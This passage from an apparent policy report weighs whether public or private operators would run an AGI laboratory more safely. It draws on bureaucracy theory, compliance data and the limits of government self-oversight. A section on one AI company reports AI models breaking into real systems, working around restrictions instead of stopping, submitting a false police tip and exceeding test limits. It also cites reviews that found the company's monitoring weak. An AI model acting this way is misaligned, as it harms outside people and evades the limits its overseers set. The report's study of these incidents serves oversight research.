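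His prediction depends on where an agency's money goes. The core budget covers the agency's own running costs, including salaries. The bureau budget adds other spending for which the agency is directly responsible, such as contracts with companies, and the program budget adds money it passes to other public bodies. Officials benefit mainly from the core budget. A laboratory staffed by civil servants would have a large core budget, so its officials might well push for growth. Officials in a small Washington office that paid contractors to build AGI would have much less reason to.

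That office would cause a different problem, because its senior people would want to advise the president on AI strategy and would happily let the contractor check the test records. In the ownership models, public control protects safety only if an official understands the shortcuts that a manager proposes. Bureau-shaping would leave the government with fewer officials who understand them.

The evidence for bureau-shaping is mixed. Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* examines two New Zealand departments. The Department of Social Welfare fits the model well. Its managers had long wanted to shed its benefit offices, and it went from 5,980 staff in 1997 to a policy ministry with fewer than 200 by late 1999. The Department of Labour, however, fought to keep its employment service because its leaders feared their policy staff would lose good information. The head of an AI agency might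 want to keep testers in-house for the same reason.

*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) draws on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior British officials about the transfer of government services to separate agencies. Politicians were the main force behind the transfer. Some officials liked management, and senior officials ended up with more management work.

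Niskanen's assumption that officials try to maximize their budgets also has little support in the evidence. Government Executive (2002) reported on a survey from 1996 and 1997 in which senior US officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. Officials at the Health and Human Services Department wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which are in their department's field. Officials may, however, tell a researcher something different from what they tell a budget committee. Studies have found no clear or general link between budget growth and benefits to officials.

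McGuire (1981), in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, tested Niskanen's model using estimates of how demand responds to price. In the model, an agency never produces beyond the point where its budget peaks, so a 1 percent fall in the unit price should raise the quantity bought by at least 1 percent. Conybeare reports that only 6 of the 19 estimates McGuire collected exceeded that threshold. Most of the studies covered local governments, whose sponsors know more about the services they buy than Congress would know about an AGI laboratory.

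Dollery and Hamburger compared both theories with the records of Australian federal agencies from 1982–83 to 1991–92. Among agencies that survived the decade, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest, average staff rose from 317 to 371, which gives Niskanen some support. But total staff fell from about 248,000 to 230,000. Only 15 of the 67 new agencies clearly came from splitting policy work from services, as Dunleavy would expect. Staff moved toward social programs and away from defense under a center-left government, which suggests that ministers had more power over the outcome than either theory allows. In an AGI project, how much the president cared about safety might likewise affect the project's safety more than these models predict.

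### Sharing the bill

Legislators have their own reasons to make a program too large. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) analyzes projects that benefit one district while taxpayers everywhere pay for them. Each legislator counts all the local benefits but only the local share of the cost. Wages and contracts are costs to the country, but the legislator whose district receives them counts them as gains.

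A hypothetical data center of size *x* costs *x* and is worth 20√x to its district. If the district pays the full cost, it builds until the last unit is worth 1, at x = 100. If it pays half, it builds until the last unit is worth 0.5, at x = 400. Its net gain is then 200, compared with 150 if it paid half the cost of the smaller project. For the country, the larger project is worth only what it costs, so the surplus of 100 from the smaller project is lost. A district that pays a tenth would choose x = 10,000, and the country would spend 10,000 on something worth 2,000.

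*A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (Weingast 1979) explains why legislators from other districts may vote for the project. Suppose 101 legislators each have a project worth *b* that costs *c*, with *b* larger than *c*. If random majorities of 51 fund only their own members' projects, each legislator can expect to gain 51/101 of *b* − *c*. If they fund every project, each gets the full *b* − *c*, so they all prefer to do that. The same habit can also lead them to fund projects that are far too large.

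Data centers, power plants and chip factories are the parts of an AGI project that would attract such support. A safety testing team needs little land and may have only a few hundred people in one place. Cost sharing would therefore increase computing power more than testing, unless Congress put a large testing center in an influential member's district. Even then, the member would want to protect the building and its jobs, but would have no particular reason to care whether the tests were good.

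### What kind of agency an AGI laboratory would be

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
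| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or police force |

The part of the laboratory that trains models looks like a production agency, because managers can see how much computing power a run used and how well the model scored. Routine safety testing is closer to procedural work, because a supervisor can check that the staff ran each required test but can't tell whether the tests prevented a disaster. The search for unknown dangers is even harder to manage. If a researcher spends six months looking for signs of deception and finds none, a manager may not be able to tell whether the researcher was thorough or idle, or whether the model is safe or hides its deception well.

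Wilson observed that managers of procedural agencies tend to control how staff do their work, since they can't judge the results. A laboratory run this way would probably complete its checklist every time, but it would have trouble defending an open-ended investigation that delayed a release, especially when officials wanted to avoid blame for the delay. A peacetime army finds out how good its preparations were when a war starts, and a laboratory might similarly find out during an accident.

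Some scholars now put less weight on such categories. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, credits Wilson with pioneering them but argues for a return to interpretation. For example, a single label would be misleading for a laboratory that contains three of the four types.

### Predictions about safety spending

These theories make different predictions about a state-run laboratory, and budget records and personnel files could prove some of them wrong.

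| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Niskanen | The director seeks every dollar for safety that Congress will give, as long as it adds to the total budget | The director turns down extra safety money with no strings attached |
| Miller and Moe | The price and amount of testing depend on whether the committee reveals its demand first | Secretive and open committees get the same terms |
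| Migué and Bélanger | Safety work that Congress did not request depends on slack and on the director's tastes | It continues unchanged when Congress removes the slack |
| Dunleavy | Senior officials hand routine testing to others and keep strategy for themselves | They fight to keep the testers, as New Zealand's Department of Labour fought for its employment service |
| Weingast and colleagues | Computing sites grow faster than testing when other districts share the cost | States that must pay half the bill ask for sites just as large |
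| Wilson | Money goes to tests that managers can count, and to other safety work mainly after an accident | Open-ended research keeps its share through years without an accident |

Most of these checks require a budget that lists safety separately from capability. The budget requests for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program, would be an obvious place to look for one. Even a separate safety line could overstate the amount of safety work, because a director who knew that Congress liked safety could move ordinary engineering into that line without changing anyone's work.

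## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

A regulator's records of violations are harder to manipulate than budget lines, which are easy to relabel. In some industries, these records cover public and private operators doing the same job under the same law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses such records to compare how often public and private owners violate American environmental law.

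### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforce the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act against both companies and governments. Konisky and Teodoro studied power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and water utilities serving at least 10,000 people under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

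| | Facilities | Government-owned | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 3,102 | 346 | 15 |
| Hospitals | 1,009 | 186 | 49 |
| Water utilities | 4,277 | 3,797 | 73 |

The models for plants and hospitals use logistic regression, which suits a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how government ownership changes the chance of a violation in a given year. The models for water utilities use negative binomial regression, which suits a count. Both sets of models control for a facility's size, its violations in the previous year, regulators' recent actions against it, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial makeup of its county. The water models also control for the water source and a rough measure of the system's age. All the models account for differences between states and between years.

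| Outcome | Coefficient on public ownership (standard error) | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance, air | 0.14 (0.07) | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violator, air | 0.25 (0.07) | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, water | 0.48 (0.13) | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations, water | 0.55 (0.11) | 29 percent more | Yes |
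| Any sanction after a violation, air | −0.01 (0.10) | 1 percent less likely | No |
| Fine after a violation, air | −0.30 (0.09) | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a violation, water | −0.25 (0.19) | 3 percent less likely | No |

The absolute gaps are small. About 11 percent of plants and hospitals were out of compliance in an average year, so "9 percent more likely" means one percentage point. The gap in health violations is 0.02 a year, or one extra violation per public utility every 50 years. The percentages also depend on the denominator, which for Konisky and Teodoro is the average for all facilities. The coefficient of 0.48 implies that a public utility has about 62 percent more health violations, from a very small base, than a private one that matches it on every control (e^0.48 ≈ 1.62).

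The monitoring violations are probably the best guide to how an AI laboratory would perform. A utility can exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but it commits a monitoring violation when its staff fail to take samples on time, analyze them properly or report the results, which is mostly management's fault. A laboratory that skipped a required test or withheld the result would be failing in the same way.

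### Why governments might obey less

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by what it costs each kind of owner to obey and to disobey. Their argument is verbal, but we can write it as an inequality. An operator obeys a rule if

C + P < q(1 − a)F + R

where *C* is the direct cost of obeying and *P* the political cost of finding the money. On the other side, *q* is the chance of a penalty, *a* the chance of getting it overturned, *F* its size and *R* the business lost through a violation. They expect *C* and *F* to be the same for everyone. A company can usually pass the cost on to customers. An agency has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes, so its *P* is higher. It also has allies in the legislature who can help it escape a penalty, and it has fewer customers and investors to lose.

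Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 10. For a company with P = 1, q = 0.5, a = 0.1 and R = 4, a penalty of 16 is enough. For an agency with P = 4, q = 0.4, a = 0.4 and R = 1, the penalty has to exceed 54. A regulator will hesitate to impose a penalty that large, because the taxpayers it is trying to protect would pay it.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." On that view, people who want strict regulation of AI should want companies to build it rather than the state.

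The data are stronger evidence for the gap between public and private operators than for this explanation of it. The regressions don't measure political repercussions, and the only statistically significant enforcement result is the one for fines. Public hospitals and utilities may also serve places that private owners avoid, and county averages account for this only roughly. No facility in the study changes ownership, so the comparison can't show how a government takeover would affect a company's record.

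Konisky and Teodoro's study is also mostly about local government. Local bodies own 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public utilities. Federal facilities also had more violations when Konisky and Teodoro estimated each level of government separately, but 15 power plants are weak evidence about the federal government. When they included every type of facility that reports to the EPA under the Clean Air Act, public ownership had no significant effect on compliance. They attribute this to the variety of plants in the larger sample.

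In an earlier study of water systems, published in 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance once other factors were equal. Konisky and Teodoro read those results as broadly consistent with their own, and the gaps in compliance are small enough that both descriptions are defensible.

Neither Teodoro nor Konisky treats the finding as a case for privatizing everything. Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations, study finds* that privatization can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky 2015) lists privatization among several remedies, along with subsidies to help agencies comply and changes to regulators' incentives. A legislature could apply the subsidy idea to an AGI project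 by paying for safety work in advance, so the director would not have to request the money each time.

### Reactors that changed hands

Nuclear power allows a better comparison because the same reactors operated under two sets of incentives. From the late 1990s, as many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new federal rule.

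Hausman found fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction under the new owners, and less radiation exposure among workers, although many politicians had feared that these owners would cut corners. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The reactors also produced more electricity. Another study, which Hausman (2014) cites in an article for the London School of Economics, put the increase at 10 percentage points.

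Hausman's explanation is that a safety incident became more expensive for the owner. An independent producer loses its profit for every day a reactor is down. The old utilities lost less from an outage because they could recover most of their costs through regulated prices. Hausman notes that this mechanism requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She adds that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

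*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) reexamined the malfunction data, corrected several problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was not statistically significant when the analysis stopped before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. The cautious conclusion is that stronger profit incentives had no clear effect on malfunctions, which is still a better outcome than critics of the sales had feared.

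The reactor sales provide only limited evidence about state ownership. "Public utility" here means a company whose prices a state commission controls, and most of the sellers had shareholders. The sales replaced a weak profit motive with a strong one. Like the old utilities, a state laboratory would keep receiving money while its work was stopped. It could therefore afford a pause more easily than a company could, but it would also lose less money from an accident that forced one.

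### Prisons

Private operators look worse in prisons, the industry Hart and colleagues had in mind when they modeled ownership. Bayer and Pozen (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities*, followed 5,322 young people released from Florida facilities run by the state, counties, nonprofits, or for-profit companies. Within a year, 57 percent of those from for-profit facilities had another court ruling against them.

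Comparable young people reoffended less after leaving other facilities than after leaving company-run ones. The rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for state facilities, 6.0 points lower for nonprofits and 7.1 points lower for county facilities. Company-run facilities were cheaper for Florida, which paid $11,563 more per release at state facilities and $6,123 more at nonprofits. Bayer and Pozen calculate that the cost of locking people up again is enough by itself to cancel the companies' savings over nonprofits. They could not settle the same comparison between companies and the state.

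Officials did not assign young people to facilities at random. When Bayer and Pozen controlled for criminal history, the security level the judge chose and conditions in the home neighborhood, the raw gaps shrank by only about a fifth. Hidden differences are therefore less likely to explain the rest, though officials may have known things that the researchers did not. Counties also ran all of Florida's boot camps, and their advantage over the companies disappears when the analysis controls for the type of program.

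*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee 2021) deals with selection more directly. Mississippi opened, expanded and closed private prisons at different times between 1996 and 2004, and it filled new private beds within two weeks. An inmate's chance of going to a private prison therefore depended partly on how many beds happened to open during the sentence. Using only that variation, Mukherjee found that inmates in private prisons served about 90 extra days, or by another measure 4.8 percent more of their sentences. The extra time cancelled half of the promised savings. The estimated effect on reoffending ranged from 5.7 percent less to 9.1 percent more, which is too uncertain to show whether private prisons raised or lowered it.

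The state paid the private prison companies for each occupied bed, so they earned more when inmates stayed longer. A parole board of five state employees decided when to release inmates, but it considered their conduct in prison, and the companies' staff wrote the conduct reports. In private prisons, 46 percent of inmates had a violation on record, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. After all the controls, inmates in private prisons were still 9 to 14 percent more likely to receive a violation.

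An AGI project could closely reproduce this arrangement. Officials would make the final decision on releasing a system, and a contractor with a financial interest in that decision would supply the test results. In Mississippi the contractor stood to earn more from delaying release, while an AI contractor would more likely earn more from speeding it up. Public operators have such interests too. Mukherjee points out that public prisons' budgets and jobs also depend on how many inmates they hold.

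### What separates the good results from the bad

In these studies, ownership alone doesn't predict which operators are safer. Other possible predictors are whether the harm costs the operator money, whether operators compete, and whether an outside body can punish them.

| Setting | Better record | Does harm cost the operator money? | Competition | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals (Konisky and Teodoro) | Private, slightly | Yes, through fines | Varies | Yes |
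| Water utilities (Konisky and Teodoro) | Private | Yes, through fines | Little | Yes |
| Reactors (Hausman) | New owners, or no clear difference | Yes, through shutdowns | Strong | Yes |
| Florida youth facilities (Bayer and Pozen) | Public and nonprofit | Hardly | For contracts | No, the buyer monitors |
| Mississippi prisons (Mukherjee) | Public on time served, unclear on reoffending | No, it earns money | For contracts, on price | No, the buyer monitors |

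Under the ownership models, private operators should do well where harm is easy to measure. The air and water data fit this prediction, but the Mississippi data do not, even though the extra days were easy to count. Florida also measured reoffending and published the results every year but did not tie payment to them. Measurement seems to help only if the operator is then penalized for the measured harm.

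Competition does not explain well when private operators do better than public ones. Private water utilities had fewer violations than public utilities despite facing hardly any competition, while prison companies competed for contracts and did worse than public prisons. Mississippi required private prison beds to be at least 10 percent cheaper than public ones, which gave the companies a reason to compete on cost. Private guards there earned $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for public guards.

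The presence of an outside regulator and the cost of harm each fit all five rows. These rows can't separate the two explanations, because regulators make harm expensive in the first three. The evidence for both is also weakest for the most serious harms, because every study counts frequent, limited ones. Hausman has to assume that fewer small malfunctions mean a lower risk of a meltdown.

Frontier AI today resembles the prisons more than the reactors, because its worst harms are hard to measure and Congress has created no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under those conditions, the evidence gives little reason to trust a for-profit operator with safety and somewhat more reason to trust a public or nonprofit one, although youth prisons are very different from AGI. If Congress created a strong regulator, the comparison could favor private operators instead, because a company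 would probably fear the regulator more than another government agency would.

### What outsiders know about one AI company

Some evidence on private operators is now available, most of it from Anthropic, which publishes periodic assessments of the danger from its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously undetected eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse.

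METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

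That review carries limited weight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after its comments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on much more non-public data. It also rates the risk from the July models as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. Outside review has therefore changed what the company publishes at least once.

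Incidents are a harder test of candor than risk ratings. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but an evaluation partner's setup had mistakenly connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

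On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, covered in Fortune's October report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

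These disclosures count in Anthropic's favor on prompt incident reporting, one of the four decisions that define a safer laboratory, though the delay in Philadelphia counts against it. They are much weaker evidence of whether the company would hold back a profitable model. We also can't use them to rank companies, because a laboratory that searches 481 million transcripts will find more problems than one that searches none.

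The nearest public counterpart comes from a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so. A public body therefore published an embarrassing account of its own testing, but it had no launch date to protect and could share the blame with the company whose model it was testing.

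No government has built a frontier model, so none has published a record to compare with those of private laboratories. Even if one did, the figures might not be comparable. Konisky and Teodoro could compare public and private owners because the EPA applied one definition of a violation to both and kept their records in the same databases. There is no common denominator for nine incidents in 43 runs with open internet access and four in a search of millions of mixed transcripts. Outside reviewers of a classified project would also need clearances and permission to publish. Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring public and private laboratories to file the same incident reports, starting before the first state project begins.

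## Whether safety law binds the government's own laboratory

A duty to report incidents does little good unless someone can enforce it, and in a state-run project the developer and the enforcer would belong to the same government. In *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), Wilson and Rachal examined public goals that one agency can reach only by changing how another behaves. They doubted that large public enterprises and public regulation could coexist.

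Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, describes four obstacles to one government agency regulating another. First, a regulator can threaten a private hospital with the loss of Medicare payments, but not a veterans' hospital, which Congress funds. Second, a public body can cite its other public duties, as the Boston Housing Authority did when it blamed its housing code violations on the need to keep rents low. Third, the regulator has no say over another agency's budget, staff or structure. Fourth, each agency can call on allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars at the time thought the courts could not settle the dispute. A government AGI laboratory would have all these advantages over its regulator, and its chief ally would probably be the president.

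Koppell objects that every example in the 1977 article is a public body, so the article can't show that private ones are easier to regulate. Regulators of private industry also have to balance competing goals, and they can rarely carry out a threat to cut off a hospital's funds. In his own preliminary comparison of published case studies, Koppell found no dramatic difference between regulating public bodies and regulating private ones, except in culture and how often judges became involved. The later data on power plants and water utilities slightly favor Wilson and Rachal.

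### Laws on frontier AI

The European Union's AI Act would not cover a purely military AGI project. Article 2 excludes AI systems that a ministry or company sells, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It also excludes systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. If a government also used its AGI in hospitals, it would lose the security exclusion for that use. Even then, each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

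California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework. A government laboratory funded by appropriations may have no revenue, and so may not qualify as large. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly targets large developers.

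Neither state could solve the problem with better wording, because the Constitution lets a state regulate a federal installation directly only if Congress has clearly consented. The Supreme Court said in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) that this protection covers a federally owned plant run by a private contractor. It would presumably also cover a government-owned, contractor-operated AI laboratory.

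Congress could bind a federal laboratory, but it would have to do so explicitly. Courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Postal Service in 2019. A frontier AI bill that put duties on any "person" who trains a large model would therefore cover OpenAI but probably not the Energy Department. It might still cover a contractor that ran one of the department's laboratories.

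### The budget office's memorandum

The main AI rules for federal agencies currently come from a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president, issued it that April to replace an earlier memorandum. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

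For such AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep a suitable degree of human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but that person works for the same agency. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

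A state AGI laboratory could avoid these practices in several ways:

| Provision in the memorandum | Consequence for an AGI laboratory |
|---|---|
| "Agency" excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including defense laboratories | A laboratory like Los Alamos is not itself a covered agency, though AI it develops on its department's behalf may be covered |
| The rules don't cover AI in national security systems | Many military and intelligence uses fall outside |
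| Intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices | A project inside one of them would be exempt |
| The rules don't cover AI used for research, unless the aim is a particular application for agency use | Early work on a general model could fall outside |
| Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them | A first deployment could go ahead as a pilot |
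| The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | A deadline that officials called critical could justify skipping a test |

The official who grants the waivers must also promote AI within the agency. However, the officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The larger gap is that the practices apply to uses of AI and not to training. A laboratory could build a model capable of serious harm, or let someone steal it, before any of the seven practices applied.

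### How agencies have complied

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place or stop using the affected systems. Their public inventories give a rough picture of the results. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk information. An unofficial count, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, found that pre-deployment testing was complete for 45 of the 445 and in progress for 82, and that agencies gave no answer for the other 318.

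The agencies' record may be better than these figures suggest. A blank field doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. Many of the 445 systems were not yet in use, and some agencies filled in their blanks only around the deadline. Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the high-impact uses, completed the fields for the 90 it had deployed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

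Other agencies complied by reclassifying their AI uses. FedScoop found that the Energy Department had moved both of its deployed high-impact uses out of that category, which exempted them from the practices. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so the new classification may well be right, but the department did not need outside approval to make it. The department had also waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos. Brookings found that agencies across the government downgraded 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight.

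Inspectors who examine an agency's own records can give better evidence than the inventories. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) reported that 73 of the Agriculture Department's 82 operational AI uses had started without the required security authorization. The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked high-impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. They blamed a process that put adoption ahead of security and governance.

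The department met its deadlines for appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a strategy and a compliance plan. It missed those for updating its policies, writing a generative AI policy and carrying out the minimum practices. Outsiders can easily see whether an agency has published a strategy, but they need an inspection to find out whether anyone assessed the risks.

Agencies can also leave systems out of their AI inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the IRS inventory omitted several AI tools. Officials said they had contracted for these tools to help build criminal cases.

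Most federal AI systems are far less dangerous than an AGI would be, and an AGI project would get much more attention from Congress and the White House. But it would also have better excuses for an exemption than the Agriculture Department did.

### Nuclear weapons sites

The Energy Department has long regulated nuclear safety at the weapons laboratories and plants it owns. It writes the rules, grants exemptions from them and enforces them against its contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, regulates most commercial reactors and can shut them down.

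Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after officials had put weapons production before safety during the Cold War. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes it as the only independent federal overseer of about 100 facilities at ten sites. The board has about 110 staff and is supposed to have five members. It can't write rules or impose penalties, but it publishes its staff's regular reports from the sites and its own recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing. By law, the Energy Department must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information.

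This arrangement worked reasonably well for years. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July that the department and its contractors had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. An earlier dispute concerned a department order that, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*, sharply limited the board's access to contractors. The two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on access in 2022.

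In the first half of 2026, the department explicitly refused eight of the board's requests, some of them for meetings and reports that had been open to the board's staff for years. The board called its access problems the most significant in its history. It could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas, and it did not receive many of the draft safety rules that the department was rewriting. The department also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes."

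The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) gives a more favorable account of the department's safety programs, describing them as a "robust regulatory framework" with several layers. That may be true, but the board needs the withheld documents to check it.

A president can also weaken the board by leaving its seats empty. It has lacked a quorum since January 31, 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, and only one member signed the July 2026 letter. The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. Outside reviews in 2018 also blamed quarrels among the board's members for low morale and poor performance, although GAO found that the board had since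 acted on most of the advice it received.

An advisory board for an AGI laboratory would have similar weaknesses. The most useful documents would be drafts and internal reviews, such as a tester's objection to a planned release, because the board would see them while it could still influence the decision. These are also the kinds of documents the Energy Department has been most reluctant to share.

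### Hazardous waste at federal sites

Congress took a different approach to hazardous waste. Ohio had tried to fine the Energy Department for pollution at its uranium plant in Fernald. In *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held, according to EPA's summary, that Congress had not made federal agencies liable to state fines for past violations of the water and hazardous waste laws.

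Within months, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act (U.S. Congress, 1992), which reversed the ruling for hazardous waste. The main change, listed in EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*, is that states can sue the federal government and collect fines and penalties. The act also lets EPA, itself part of the executive branch, order other federal agencies to comply.

Congress gave the Energy Department special terms for waste that is both hazardous and radioactive, because the department had large stocks and few ways to treat them. For three years, states generally could not fine it for storing this waste. Since then, under the U.S. Code's *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities*, it has been exempt from such fines only while it follows an approved plan. Congress could similarly protect an AGI laboratory from penalties for as long as the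 laboratory followed a safety plan that an outside body had approved.

States have used this power to seek large penalties. After a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in 2014, New Mexico proposed penalties of about $54 million against the department and its contractors. They settled the dispute in a deal worth more than $70 million, mostly for roads and other projects in the state. The department had to negotiate with New Mexico, which it doesn't have to do with the safety board.

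It is harder to say how much cleaner the act made federal sites, because weapons production was shrinking and cleanup budgets were growing at the same time. Defenders of immunity also argued that federal sites had corrected most violations without being fined. Agency officials don't pay the fines themselves. The act covers only solid and hazardous waste, so the 1992 ruling still protects federal agencies from such fines under the Clean Water Act. Congress would have to consent again before agencies could face such fines under an AI safety law.

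### Inspection, publication and the power to stop work

An overseer needs three powers: to see the work, to tell others about it and to stop it. The existing overseers have different combinations of them:

| Overseer | Inspect | Publish | Stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's chief AI officer | Yes | Summaries of waivers | Can end a use, but answers to the agency head |
| Inspector general | Yes, with security exceptions in some departments | Yes | No |
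| Nuclear safety board | Yes by law, less in practice | Yes | No |
| State waste regulator | Yes | Yes | Fines and orders, for waste only |

Inspection matters most, because an overseer can't report or stop work it doesn't know about. Publishing findings can be enough, even without the power to stop work, when the head of the department fears embarrassment. This may explain the board's long period of good relations. For AGI, publication might come too late, because a public report takes weeks and a laboratory could finish a training run or deploy a model in that time.

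Secrecy weakens all three powers. Some departments can block audits by their own inspectors. The secretary of defense, for example, can prohibit an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, although Congress must be notified. The Energy Department did not need to cite classification in the refusals that the safety board listed. It called some material "pre-decisional" and said other items were outside the board's mission.

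Classification can also stop inspectors from publishing their findings, so that only a few cleared legislators learn of a problem. Those legislators can question officials in private but can't seek support from voters or the press, so an agency head has less to fear from them.

Secrecy can block punishment even when Congress has written penalties into law. The hazardous waste law lets the president exempt a federal site if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it. In 1995, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, President Bill Clinton exempted the base from any waste law that might require it to disclose classified information. A president would have a much stronger security argument for exempting an AGI laboratory. The waste-law exemption lasts at most a year at a time and the president must report it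 to Congress, whereas under the AI memorandum an agency's own AI officer can waive a safety test.

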